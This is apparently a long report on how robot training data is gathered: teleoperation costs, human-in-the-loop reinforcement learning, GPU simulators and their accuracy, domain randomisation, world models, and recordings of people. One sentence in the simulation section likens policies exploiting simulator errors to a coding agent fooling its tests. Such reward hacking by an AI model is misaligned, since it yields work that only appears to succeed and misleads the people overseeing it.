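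For *RT-1* (2022), Brohan, Brown and colleagues wanted robots that could follow hundreds of different instructions in office kitchens, such as opening a drawer or standing a bottle upright. With trial and error, someone has to close the drawer again after each successful attempt, and a robot making random movements will almost never complete a task with several steps. Google therefore switched from trial and error to imitation and had people demonstrate the tasks by teleoperation.

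| Google project | Robots | Duration | Episodes | Episodes per robot per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping arms (2016) | 6–14 | 2 months | 800,000 | at least 29,000 |
| QT-Opt (2018) | 7 | 4 months | 580,000 | 21,000 |
| RT-1 (2022) | 13 | 17 months | 130,000 | 590 |

Output per robot fell by a factor of about 35 between QT-Opt and RT-1. The wider range of tasks and the need for an operator in every episode probably account for a lot of the drop. Google's early arms were cheap to run because bin picking, unlike most useful jobs, resets itself and can be graded automatically. The RT-1 robots may also have spent much of the 17 months on other work, such as testing policies. Longer episodes don't explain the drop, since *UniWAM* (2026) lists about 340 hours of RT-1 data, or about nine seconds per episode if that covers the whole collection.

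### The large collections

After RT-1, researchers pooled their recordings and companies built larger operations.

| Collection | Episodes | Hours | Who collected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment (2023) | over 1 million | about 2,000 | 21 institutions, with 22 kinds of robot |
| DROID (2024) | 76,000 successful | 350 | 50 people on three continents |
| AgiBot World (2024) | 1,001,552 | 2,976 | AgiBot |
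| Data for π0 (2024) | not given | about 10,000 | Physical Intelligence |
| ABC-130K (2026) | 134,806 | 3,553 | XDOF, a data start-up |

Open X-Embodiment mostly gathered existing datasets into one format, and most of the recordings came from tidy labs. Karl Pertsch, one of its organisers, told Davison in *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that the project took only a few months. He said the largest datasets used in research before then held a few tens of hours, which may be true of universities but not of Google.

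DROID's organisers wanted more realistic places, including graduate students' homes, and one organiser spent a lot of time driving robots around in rented vans. *RxBrain* (2026) counts 564 scenes in 52 buildings. The 350 hours come to seven per collector, which suggests that variety adds costs that the hourly price of a fixed station doesn't include.

The size of DROID also depends on what one counts. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives about 95,000 episodes and 500 hours, probably because that count includes failed attempts. RxBrain's developers kept only 255.6 hours after their own checks, which is about half of the recorded data if 500 hours is the full amount.

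Hours are a better measure than episodes for comparing collections. AgiBot World has more than seven times as many episodes as ABC-130K but fewer hours, because its episodes average 10.7 seconds and ABC-130K's average 95. Neither measure shows how varied the data is. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), which introduces ABC-130K, reports 195 tasks in the dataset. XDOF calls ABC-130K the largest open dataset for two-armed robots, according to SiliconANGLE's *Robotic teleoperation data startup XDOF launches with $70M in funding* (2026).

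Companies have collected more data than they have published. Physical Intelligence gathered its roughly 10,000 hours in about a year, according to the blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. It used them to train π0, its first robot foundation model (a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and adapt to particular robots and tasks). The station in the example produces 500 usable hours a year, so 20 of them could have produced 10,000 hours in a year. At $322 per hour, the data would have cost about $3.2 million. That is less than the $5 million to $49 million it would cost to buy as many coding tasks as DeepSeek used for one model.

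The biggest teleoperated collections in 2026 probably hold tens of thousands of hours. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives "tens of thousands of hours" for π*0.6, the laundry-folding model from the first section. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained LingBot-VLA 2.0 on 50,000 hours of robot data from 20 robot configurations (*From Foundation to Application*, 2026), though some of that data may not come from teleoperation.

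Larger numbers usually include other kinds of data. Scale AI told Davison that it had collected over 100,000 hours in a year, but this includes data that robots gathered without an operator. The 100,000 hours in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) come from handheld grippers, which people use without a robot, and Xiaomi's own robots supplied only about 7,200 hours. CnTechPost's *Agibot's new dataset aims to push robots out of lab* (2026) gives an industry estimate of around 100,000 hours of data for the whole humanoid industry.

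Scaling up much further would be expensive, but no more than large AI companies already spend. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* gives a rough guess of a billion dollars to run 1,000 robots for a year on sufficiently varied tasks. At the example's rates, 1,000 stations working one shift a day would produce 500,000 usable hours for about $160 million. The blog post assumes more expensive robots and much more varied settings. Judging by DROID, the variety could easily account for a large part of the difference. The hourly cost could fall if robots recorded data while doing paid work.

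### Learning one task in a few hours

Reinforcement learning on real robots no longer needs hundreds of thousands of attempts, at least for a narrow task. The best-known example is a system called HIL-SERL. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it achieved near-perfect success on most of its tasks after one to two and a half hours of practice. The tasks included inserting a memory module into a circuit board, assembling parts of a shelf and flipping an object in a pan.

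Before practice starts, a person records 20 to 30 demonstrations and trains a small grader to recognise success from camera images. The robot then attempts the task while the person watches. When it gets stuck or is about to make a mistake, the person takes over with a hand controller, steers it back on course and returns control. The robot learns from these corrections what to do in the situations where it fails, and it needs fewer of them as it improves.

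The training program also uses each recorded movement many times. The GRPO method in the first section compares fresh attempts by the current model, so it can make only limited use of old ones. HIL-SERL learns to predict the eventual score of each action, and it can learn this from attempts by earlier versions of the policy as well as from the human demonstrations and corrections. On average, its policies succeeded about twice as often as policies that only imitated people, and they finished 1.8 times faster.

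At the example's rate of $67 per paid hour, two hours of practice cost $134. At two hours per task, one station could cover 1,000 tasks in a working year. If robots only had to do a fixed list of factory jobs, robot time would hardly be an obstacle.

But the two hours don't include preparing each task. Someone has to set up the cameras, record demonstrations, train the grader and limit where the robot can move. They then have to stay to make corrections and help with resets. All this could easily take longer than the practice. The tasks were also short, and the objects stayed within a small, prepared area. There is no reason to expect a policy that can insert one memory module to work with a different connector, let alone in a cluttered room, so a "task" here is much narrower than a job like clearing a kitchen table. HIL-SERL can train a robot to do one such task well with little practice,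 but a home robot would meet new objects and layouts every day, and nobody can prepare a training session for each of them.

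## Simulated worlds for training robots

A physics simulator lets a robot practice without the hardware, operators and resets that make real practice expensive. An hour of simulated motion often costs less than a cent in computing. Policies that learn to walk in simulation now work well on real robots. Handling objects is harder to teach this way, because contact, friction and soft materials are difficult to simulate and realistic scenes take a lot of work to build.

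### How a simulator works

A simulator stores the position, orientation and velocity of every object in a scene. It moves the scene forward in small time steps, often a hundredth of a second each. One step goes like this:

1. The policy's action sets a target for each joint, and a model of the motors converts the targets into forces.
2. The simulator checks which objects are touching.
3. It calculates the contact forces that stop objects from passing through each other. It also calculates friction, which can't exceed the friction coefficient μ times the force pressing the surfaces together.
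4. It updates the velocity v and then the position x of each object. For an object of mass m under a total force F, over a time step Δt:

   new v = v + (F/m) × Δt

   new x = x + new v × Δt

5. It calculates the score and the next observation. If the policy uses cameras, the simulator also has to draw the images.

The time steps have to be short because a simple simulator checks for contact only once per step. If each step is a hundredth of a second, a cup falling at 2 metres per second moves 2 cm per step, so it could be 2 cm inside the table before the simulator detects the contact. Halving the step length roughly doubles the amount of computation.

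Simulating contact between objects usually takes the most computation. In a stack of blocks, pressing on the top one changes the forces between all the blocks below it. The simulator can't compute each contact separately, so it typically starts from a guess and corrects all the forces several times per step.

### Thousands of copies on one GPU

A GPU is good at doing the same calculation on many numbers at once, so a simulator can store thousands of robots in one table and update every row together. Older systems calculated the physics on ordinary processors, trained the neural network on a GPU, and constantly copied data between the two. Keeping everything on the GPU cut some training times from days or weeks on thousands of processor cores to hours on a single GPU, according to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025).

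*SmallSatSim* (2026), a simulator for small spacecraft, shows how the copies add up. One copy ran at 225 times real time. With 4,096 copies on the same GPU, each slowed to 133.6 times real time, but the experience rate from the first section was enormous:

E = 4,096 × 133.6 ≈ 547,000

That is about 62 years of experience per hour. But this version leaves out contact, so the spacecraft can't bump into anything.

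### What the headline speeds measure

A simulator called Genesis became famous in December 2024 for running at 43 million steps per second, or 430,000 times real time. The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* notes that this speed was for simple simulations. The simulated scene was a single robot arm holding still.

*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators on one gaming GPU, with cameras off and a time step of 0.01 seconds. In the first scene, an arm moves at random with nothing else to touch. In the second, a stack of 27 cubes falls to the floor. Each speed is the total across as many copies as the simulator could run.

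| Simulator | Arm, steps per second | Cubes, steps per second | Error in a real collision test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 11,124,000 | 22,340 | 4.8 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 3,541,000 | 166,000 | 4.2 cm |
| MJX | 1,905,000 | 5,340 | 4.0 cm |
| Isaac Lab | 1,851,000 | 471,890 | 5.4 cm |
| ManiSkill | 149,000 | 73,750 | 2.5 cm |
| MuJoCo Playground | 135,000 | 30 | 3.4 cm |
| Madrona | not supported | 481,080 | 211.6 cm |

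Genesis is the fastest for the arm but only the fifth fastest for the cubes. It simulates 111,000 hours of experience per hour for the arm and 223 for the cubes, a roughly 500-fold difference. Each simulated arm ran slightly slower than a real one, at 0.85 times real time, so the gain came entirely from running 131,072 arms at once.

At $2 per GPU-hour, simulating the cubes in Genesis still costs less than a cent per simulated hour. In the previous section's example, a usable hour of teleoperation cost $268 before processing.

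Soft objects are slower to simulate too. *CRESSim-Neo* (Ou, Naheen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for surgical robots that runs 2.03 million steps per second when a cart balances a pole, but only 8,860 when a robot pushes a soft object. For most of the more demanding tasks, training ran at close to the speed of the simulation alone, so the physics took up most of the time. Simulating cameras adds more time, which most headline speeds leave out.

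The last column of the table comes from a test in which a steel ball rolls down a ramp into a stack of 27 wooden cubes. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compared where the cubes ended up in 16 real trials and 16 simulated ones. The error is the average distance each simulated cube would have to move to match the real pattern. The cubes are 2 cm wide, so six of the seven simulators were off by one to three cube widths. In the seventh, Madrona, friction barely slowed the cubes and they slid for metres.

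Some of this error would remain even with perfect physics, because 16 chaotic collisions are too few to give a precise average. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, copies of the simulation with identical starting positions ended with their cubes 4 to 5 cm apart. The GPU adds numbers in a varying order, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow with each collision.

### Domain randomisation

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces it to four causes: the simulated physics is wrong, real sensors behave differently from simulated ones, the robot meets situations that training didn't cover, or the simulator counts something as a success that would fail in reality.

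Developers can reduce the gap by measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator to match. For what they can't measure precisely, they use domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings during training so that the policy has to cope with all of them. The goal is to find the policy θ that maximises

average of J(θ, ξ) over many random choices of ξ

where ξ is a set of physical settings, such as friction, mass and delay, and J is the policy's expected score in a world with those settings.

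Suppose a gripper holds a 0.5 kg bottle between two fingers. Friction has to carry the weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least mg/(2μ), where m is the bottle's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction. That is 4.9 newtons if μ is 0.5 and 6.1 newtons if μ is 0.4. A policy trained only with μ at 0.5 may learn to press with 5 newtons, and it will drop a slightly more slippery bottle. If μ varies between 0.3 and 0.6 in training, the policy learns to press with at least 8.2 newtons and can hold any bottle in that range.

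The robot might also crush a paper cup. Very wide ranges produce overcautious policies, so developers do better with moderate variation around realistic values. They can also give the policy a memory of recent observations, so the robot can start with a gentle grip and tighten it when the bottle slips.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, 2025) trained simulated humanoid robots to walk while varying friction, mass, motor response, the delay before an action takes effect and, for one robot, the centre of mass. They also made the ground uneven and pushed the robots every few seconds. Policies that use cameras also need variation in lighting, textures and camera positions.

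Varying whole scenes can help even when the developer knows exactly where the robot will work. *Physical AI* describes an experiment in which policies trained in a set of similar scenes succeeded 90% of the time in the original real scene, compared with 25% for policies trained in a single faithful copy of it.

### From a robot hand to walking in minutes

In 2018, OpenAI used only simulation, with randomised physics and images, to train a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. It reported about 100 years of simulated practice in 50 hours, using 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs. That is an experience rate of about 17,500, close to the 18,000 of the imaginary simulation lab in the first section.

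The following year, OpenAI trained the same kind of hand to solve a Rubik's cube, with roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. Whenever the policy performed well enough, the training program widened the range of a physical setting in the simulation, so the simulated worlds became more varied. The real hand succeeded in six of ten trials with cubes that needed 15 face rotations, and in two of ten with the hardest cubes, which needed 26. The cube had built-in sensors. A conventional program chose which face to turn next, so the policy learned only to carry out the turns.

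Learning to walk took far less practice. In 2021, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained the four-legged robot ANYmal by simulating thousands of copies of it on a single GPU. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for uneven ground, and the policy worked on the real robot.

Humanoids are harder to train because they have more joints and fall more easily. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) notes that a two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, which would take months on a real machine. Seo and colleagues trained walking policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one gaming GPU, and ran policies on both real robots. They also used four larger GPUs to train the G1 to copy human movements, including a dance more than two minutes long.

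In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) cut the G1's training time for walking on rough ground to 46 seconds on four data-centre GPUs. This excludes start-up, which takes between 20 seconds and about three minutes. They have tested the policy only in simulation.

At $2 per GPU-hour, the 15-minute run costs 50 cents, so training is no longer a significant cost for basic walking. Seo and colleagues describe the remaining work as a cycle in which developers try the policy on a real robot, discover what the simulator got wrong, correct it and train again. Faster training shortens only the last of these steps.

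### Why handling objects is harder

A walking robot mostly touches hard ground with its feet. The manufacturer knows the size and mass of every part of its body, and a basic walking policy doesn't need cameras. If a foot slips by a centimetre, the robot can often recover with its next step, whereas a gripper that slips that far may drop a glass.

A robot that handles objects also has to deal with properties that nobody has measured. A block on a 20° slope slides if its friction coefficient is below tan 20°, or 0.364, so a simulator predicts that the block will slide if the coefficient is set to 0.35 but not if it is set to 0.38. Few people know the friction coefficient of a cereal box that accurately, and it changes if the box is wet.

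Some simulators also simplify contact. MuJoCo, one of the most widely used, lets objects sink into each other slightly because this makes the forces easier to calculate. This does no harm in most tasks, but when a robot pushes a plug into a tight socket, the simulated plug can slide in where a real one would jam.

Cloth, cables and food need a different kind of simulation because they bend and stretch. Modern methods can stop simulated cloth from passing through itself, but someone still has to measure how stiff a particular shirt is. Touch is another weak point. Many touch sensors use a tiny camera to film a soft pad from inside as it deforms, and simulators reproduce both the pad and the optics only roughly.

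Reinforcement learning makes these errors worse because the policy can learn to exploit them. It may learn that an object sticks to the gripper when it should slide, or that pushing two objects into each other produces a useful force. This is the same problem as a coding agent fooling its tests. *Physical AI* recommends replaying some successful attempts with a smaller time step or slightly different contact settings, and discarding any behaviour that stops working.

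### Who builds the scenes?

A walking robot can practise on randomly generated bumps and slopes, but a robot learning kitchen work needs a simulated kitchen. As well as looking right, every object in it needs a realistic mass, friction and solid shape, and every door needs a hinge in the right place. If a cabinet's hinge is wrong, a policy can't learn from the simulation how to open the real cabinet.

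Someone also has to write the scoring rules. Seo and colleagues needed fewer than ten terms for walking, such as following the commanded speed, staying upright and not crossing the feet. The same rules work on almost any terrain, but folding a shirt and loading a dishwasher each need their own. A rule can be too easy to satisfy. A simulator might count a plug as inserted when it reaches the right depth, even though a real plug would fall out.

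Large libraries of simulated scenes now exist. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, has released MolmoSpaces, which contains over 230,000 indoor scenes and 130,000 objects. The institute argues that progress will depend on building richer virtual worlds instead of collecting private robot data.

AI models can do some of the work of building simulated worlds. One system in *Physical AI*, SceneSmith, generates rooms with about 71 objects each, and 95.6% of the objects stay in place when the physics simulation starts, though this only shows that the rooms are stable. In a harder test, Video2World, AI agents rebuild a scene from a video so that a simulated robot can repeat the task. The best of nine agents succeeded on 25.5% of the tasks, compared with 58.8% for reconstructions made with human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered the objects' shapes more accurately than any other agent, but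 it succeeded on only 10.7% of the tasks. Physical details therefore seem to be a bigger obstacle than appearance.

### Simulated data for manipulation

Simulation already works well for tasks that depend mainly on the shape and position of solid objects. The clearest example in *Physical AI* is InternData-A1, a collection of 630,000 simulated robot recordings. A model pretrained only on this data matched π0, Physical Intelligence's first foundation model, on simulated and real tasks. Physical Intelligence had trained π0 largely on real robot data, including roughly 10,000 hours of recordings. At the previous section's total of $322 per usable hour, which includes processing, those hours would have cost about $3.2 million.

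Realistic images help too. SplatSim combines a physics simulator with images reconstructed from real scenes. Policies trained on its data succeeded 86% of the time on real robots, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

Many developers train robots on simulated and real data together. Across several tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid, adding simulated data improved real-world performance by an average of 38%. In a study of a robot pushing an object across a table, adding simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data was scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the researchers also added real data. Making the simulator's physics more accurate helped more than making its images more realistic. Simulation can replace a lot of real data, but probably not all of it for tasks that depend on physical contact.

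### World models

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. It learns from examples instead of calculating forces, and it can simulate things that are hard to describe with equations.

Some world models predict only a few numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. Bohlinger and Peters used one for their 46-second walking policy. An ordinary simulator runs 4,096 robots and records what happens. The world model learns from these records to predict each robot's next state, and the policy is then trained inside the model for about one second at a time.

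The world model runs about 65 times faster than the simulator on the same GPU. Each attempt is also more informative, because the training program can calculate directly how a small change to each action would affect the score. The GRPO method in the first section has to compare whole attempts to find out which actions were good. The policy reached its target with one-eighth as many simulator steps as the fastest conventional method.

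Video world models predict what the robot's cameras will see. They can learn from ordinary recordings, so engineers don't have to specify physical properties such as the stiffness of a shirt. They cost much more to run because they generate every image. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates worlds that a user can explore in real time. If a similar model needed one $2-an-hour GPU per copy, an hour of experience would cost $2, which is over 100,000 times as much as an hour with the Genesis arm but less than 1% of the cost of teleoperation. A large model could need several GPUs per copy.

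The main weakness of world models is that their errors accumulate, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. If every step made the error 1% larger, an error of 1 mm would grow to 1.6 mm after 50 steps and 14.5 cm after 500. Bohlinger and Peters limited each imagined attempt to 48 steps and calculated the score and the height of the ground exactly. Genie 3's worlds stay consistent for a few minutes, which is long for a video model but shorter than some household jobs.

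World models are also unreliable in situations missing from their training data. A model trained on successful demonstrations tends to predict that every grasp will succeed, because its training data contains few failed grasps. A system called PlayWorld addresses this by training on recordings of robots playing with objects on their own, including slips and collisions.

Even so, policies can learn useful things from predicted video. *Physical AI* describes two of the best results:

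- DreamGen generates videos of a humanoid doing new tasks. A second model works out which actions would produce the movements in the videos, and the policy learns from these. With real demonstrations of only one pick-and-place task in one room, the robot learned 22 new behaviours.
- VLAW uses real attempts to improve a world model, then trains the policy on attempts inside that model. Success on a real robot rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy. Training directly on the successful real attempts, without the world model, gave a result 11.6% lower.

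If the 11.6% also means percentage points, real attempts alone account for about 28 points of VLAW's 39-point improvement, and the world model accounts for the rest.

### DREAM: one minute of video instead of teleoperation

The previous section ended with a robot that needs a new training session for every new object and layout. Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, tried to replace most of that session with simulation. Their system works in five stages:

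1. A person films the workspace for one minute and describes the task in words. Software reconstructs the scene in 3D and adds models of the objects made from a few photographs.
2. A language model turns the instruction into a goal and a set of rules for judging success. It can only choose from rules that people have already programmed.
3. A planning program works out how to do the task and produces 50 successful source demonstrations in a simulator.
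4. The system moves the objects to new positions and adapts the source demonstrations to fit. It keeps only the attempts that pass the success rules and look physically plausible, which is about a third of them (33.0% for one task and 32.6% for the other).
5. It creates camera images for the remaining demonstrations and uses them to train an existing robot model.

Sato and colleagues tested DREAM on a real robot arm with two tasks: putting a block in a bowl, and putting a banana and then a peach on a plate. They trained two models, π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA, and gave each 15 attempts per task.

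| Task and model | 100 teleoperated demonstrations | 1,000 generated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Block, π0.5 | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Block, SmolVLA | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Fruit, π0.5 | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Fruit, SmolVLA | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Each of DREAM's three wins is by a single attempt, so the results show the two methods are roughly equal on the block task and, with π0.5, on the fruit task. A generated demonstration is less useful than a teleoperated one, partly because the generated movements include unnecessary wrist twists.

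DREAM takes 36 minutes to produce its first usable demonstration of the block task and 95 minutes for the fruit task, mostly because planning is slow. After that, each demonstration takes a few seconds. Sato and colleagues calculate that DREAM becomes faster than teleoperation after 73 demonstrations of the block task and 168 of the fruit task.

These figures allow an estimate of how much data each method collects in the same time. At the break-even point of n demonstrations, the time saved by generating them equals the fixed time F. Each generated demonstration therefore saves F/n, or about 30 seconds for the block and 34 for the fruit. If a generated demonstration takes three seconds, a teleoperated one takes about 33 seconds for the block and 37 for the fruit.

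| Estimate | Block | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 100 teleoperated demonstrations | 54 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Generated demonstrations in the same time | about 370 | 0 |
| Time for 1,000 generated demonstrations | 86 minutes | 145 minutes |
| Teleoperated demonstrations in the same time | about 160 | about 240 |

With an hour to prepare, teleoperation is clearly better for the fruit task, because DREAM would still be planning. For the block task, it's unclear whether 370 generated demonstrations would beat 100 teleoperated ones. The comparison in the first table is a little unfair to teleoperation, since an operator could have recorded well over 100 demonstrations in the time DREAM took to produce 1,000.

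DREAM is useful mainly because it automates most of the work, saving about an hour of an operator's time per task, worth $67 at the previous section's rate. The saving is small for one task but could be large for a company that has to prepare robots for thousands of different workplaces. Someone still has to film each workspace and calibrate the robot's cameras.

So far, the method works only with solid objects on a table where nothing else moves. It also succeeds less often on longer tasks. The planner's success rate fell from 100% on the block episodes to 62% on the fruit episodes, which were 2.7 times as long.

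## Recordings of people as robot training data

A company can also avoid the cost of teleoperation by recording people as they do jobs such as folding shirts and opening drawers with their own hands. People work several times faster this way than when steering a robot, and they can do it in any home or workplace. However, the recordings lack the commands that would make a robot do the same thing, and software can only estimate them.

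### How much faster is it?

*Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares the speed of three ways of collecting demonstrations for a two-armed robot. In teleoperation, operators steered the robot with leader arms. In human recording, people did the tasks by hand in front of a camera. In simulation, software generated robot movements on one gaming GPU. Averaged over four tasks, human recording and simulation each produced demonstrations about five times as fast as teleoperation. For stacking two bowls, teleoperation produced 20 demonstrations an hour and human recording produced 100. The other tasks were pressing a service bell, putting bread in a cabinet and lifting a roller with both hands.

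These are all short tabletop tasks. The camera and hand-tracking headset stood on a tripod at the height of the robot's head, so nobody had to keep their hands in view of a moving camera. People also recorded in 12 prepared scenes instead of travelling to different homes, which would have taken longer.

*Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* gives a similar ratio of 5.6, with 214 episodes per person-hour from human recording and 38 from teleoperation. Human recording produced 45 minutes of footage per person-hour instead of 14, or 3.2 times as much. People also completed each episode 1.75 times as fast, which accounts for the rest of the difference. Each teleoperation session used two people. If one operator could manage alone, the ratio would fall to 2.8.

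The American robot station from the section on robot experience allows a rough price comparison. Without a robot, the remaining costs are $40 an hour for the worker and $18 for supervision. If the worker records for 45 minutes of each paid hour and the company discards a quarter of the footage, a usable hour costs

$58 / (0.75 × 0.75) = $103

compared with $268 for teleoperation. An hour of human footage also contains more episodes, so each one costs about 36 cents instead of $1.64. These figures leave out cameras and processing. Footage could cost much less if people wore cameras while doing their ordinary jobs.

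### From web video to exoskeletons

*Physical AI* arranges data sources in a pyramid, with cheap, plentiful and varied recordings at the base and expensive recordings from the target robot at the tip. Felix and Yanase rate the sources similarly. They describe egocentric video, which shows a task from the person's own viewpoint, as very cheap and highly varied, and teleoperation as expensive and narrow.

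| Source | Equipment | What it records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web video | None | Images, often with sound | 3D hand positions, forces, robot joints |
| Head-mounted camera | Camera glasses or a headset | The person's view, sometimes with hand positions | Forces, robot joints |
| Handheld gripper | A few hundred dollars | Wrist view, gripper path and opening | Forces, arm joints |
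| Glove or hand tracker | A wearable rig | Finger joints and hand position | Most forces, robot joints |
| Exoskeleton | About $600 for two arms | Joint angles that match the robot's arms | Most forces, the robot's response |
| Teleoperation | About $20,000 with two robot arms | Robot images, commands and results | Often touch |

Web video covers more objects and places than any company could film, but the camera may be in any position and the hands are often out of view. Even footage filmed for research may lack data on hand positions. Ego4D, for example, contains several thousand hours of everyday life that people filmed with wearable cameras, but *Ego Guidance* (2026) treats it as "action-free" video because it has no usable action labels.

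Some headsets track the wearer's hands while filming. EgoDex contains 829 hours of recordings made with Apple's Vision Pro, covering 194 tabletop tasks and including the 3D positions of the head, upper body and fingers. Fang and colleagues cite a tracking error of about 1.7 cm for the headset they used, which matters little for picking up a bowl but is too large for inserting a plug into a socket.

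A handheld gripper has the same fingers as the robot, so software doesn't have to estimate how two metal fingertips would reproduce a human grasp. The best-known design is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). A person squeezes a handle to close the gripper, a wrist camera films the objects, and software calculates the gripper's path from the images and a motion sensor. In 12 person-hours, three people used UMI to record 1,400 demonstrations of arranging a cup, across 30 locations. On one task, recording demonstrations with UMI was more than three times as fast as steering a robot with a 3D mouse.

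Gloves and hand trackers are more useful for robots with fingers. One system, DexCap, collected data three times as fast as teleoperation. The recordings still have to be converted if the robot's hand has different proportions or fewer joints.

An exoskeleton is a frame that the person wears or moves, with joints arranged like the robot's. Sensors in the frame measure the joint angles directly, which leaves little to infer about the arm's position. People using a two-armed version called AirExo-2 averaged 5.7 seconds on a task, compared with 17.3 seconds by teleoperation. But the frame suits only one type of robot arm, and it doesn't show how the robot's motors would respond to a heavy load.

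Most of these recordings don't include force. A bottle looks almost the same whether the person squeezes it with 5 newtons or 15, so the policy can't learn from the images how hard to grip. Some newer handheld devices have touch sensors, but these make the devices more expensive, and their data is useful only if the robot has similar sensors.

### Estimating the missing commands

A common way to turn a human recording into robot training data has five steps:

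1. Software finds the position of the camera, wrists and fingertips in each frame. With one ordinary camera, it has to guess the scale, because a 10 cm movement at a distance of 50 cm covers as many pixels as a 12 cm movement at 60 cm.
2. It describes each fingertip relative to the wrist. If the fingertip is at q, the wrist is at o and the matrix R gives the wrist's rotation, the relative position is

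   q_local = Rᵀ(q − o)

The software measures positions relative to the wrist, so a fingertip 8 cm in front of the wrist has the same coordinates wherever the person is standing. It then converts the hand shape for the robot. For a simple gripper, it can use the distance between thumb and index finger as the gripper's opening. Next, it calculates the joint angles that would put the robot's hand in the right place, and discards movements that the arm can't reach. Finally, it slows the movement down. Fang and colleagues slowed theirs to a third of the original speed.

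Training can also skip part of this conversion. In *SiMDex*, Lin, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a robot with two arms and two multi-fingered hands. The policy outputs 88 numbers at each moment. People and robots share 42 of these, which describe wrist movement and fingertip positions. The other 46 are commands for the robot's joints, which a human recording can't supply. The training program ignores those 46 when it processes human data, so the policy learns them only from robot demonstrations.

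When a video has no hand positions, a neural network can compress the change between two frames into a short code, known as a latent action. A small amount of robot data then teaches the policy which commands correspond to each code. This makes web video usable, but tracked hand positions are probably better when available. In the bowl task, Fang and colleagues' policy succeeded in 75% of trials when it learned to predict hand positions from the human recordings, and in 40% when it learned only from the images, though there were only 20 trials of each.

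A simulator can supply robot movements too. *Real2Sem2Real* reconstructs a task from one human video and plans how a robot would do it. One minute of human time and about two and a half hours of computing produced 2,000 simulated episodes, while an operator could record about 150 teleoperated demonstrations in two hours. The simulated episodes are much less varied than 2,000 separate recordings, because they all derive from one person's way of doing the task.

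### The largest collections

Collections of human recordings are now far larger than collections of robot recordings. *HumanScale* (2026) estimates that all public robot data totals about 20,000 hours.

| Collection | Hours | Contents | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoDex | 829 | Tabletop tasks with tracked hands | Public dataset |
| Open-AoE | 2,000 | About a million captioned clips | Public dataset |
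| Ego4D | 3,670 | Everyday activities | Public dataset |
| Egocentric-100K | about 100,000 | Egocentric video | Public dataset |
| HumanNet (2026) | 1 million | Human activity, over 800,000 hours of it egocentric | Research paper |
| Data for GEN-0 (November 2025) | 270,000 | Handling objects in homes and workplaces | Company claim |
| Data for GEN-1 (April 2026) | over 500,000 | Handling objects | Company claim |

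The size of a collection doesn't show how much of it is useful for robots. An hour of someone walking to a shop counts as much towards the total as an hour of cooking. HumanScale uses 5,000 of HumanNet's million hours for pretraining, or 0.5%.

GEN-0 and GEN-1 are robot foundation models from the start-up Generalist AI. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* says that the company collects data with "data hands", pincers that people wear while doing manual work. The recordings match a robot's movements more closely than footage from a head-mounted camera does, because the person handles objects with something like a gripper.

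Generalist's collection grew by about 230,000 hours in the five months between the two announcements, or 46,000 hours a month. At the rates in the price example, recording people at that pace would take about 490 full-time workers. Teleoperation would need about 1,100 stations, each with an operator and a robot. Half a million hours would cost roughly $52 million with human recording and $134 million with teleoperation, before processing. Generalist hasn't published its costs, and lower wages in other countries could make both totals much smaller.

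Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* claims that robotics is "no longer limited by data". It bases this on a power law in which each doubling of the pretraining data reduces the error in the model's predicted actions by about the same percentage. If the exponent were 0.1, going from 270,000 to 500,000 hours of data would reduce the error by 6%. The company also reports that models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as data increased, while those with seven billion or more kept improving.

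Lower prediction error doesn't always mean more completed tasks. *Physical AI* cites an experiment in which the version of a policy with the lowest error on held-out recordings succeeded significantly less often than the best version. Generalist's results also come from its own tasks and haven't been peer reviewed. The results are reasonable evidence that large models can learn from more of this data, but they don't show how many more hours of it a robot would need before it could work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

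Generalist's *GEN-1* describes its successor as a "step change" but says it can't do every task. According to The Robot Report, the company added that some jobs need a success rate above 99%. At 99%, a robot that packs 500 boxes in a shift still fails about five times. The product directory Humanoid.guide lists a GEN-1.5 from August 2026 and describes it as able to learn a task from a 3-to-12-second video without further training. The listing doesn't give a number of hours or cite an independent test.

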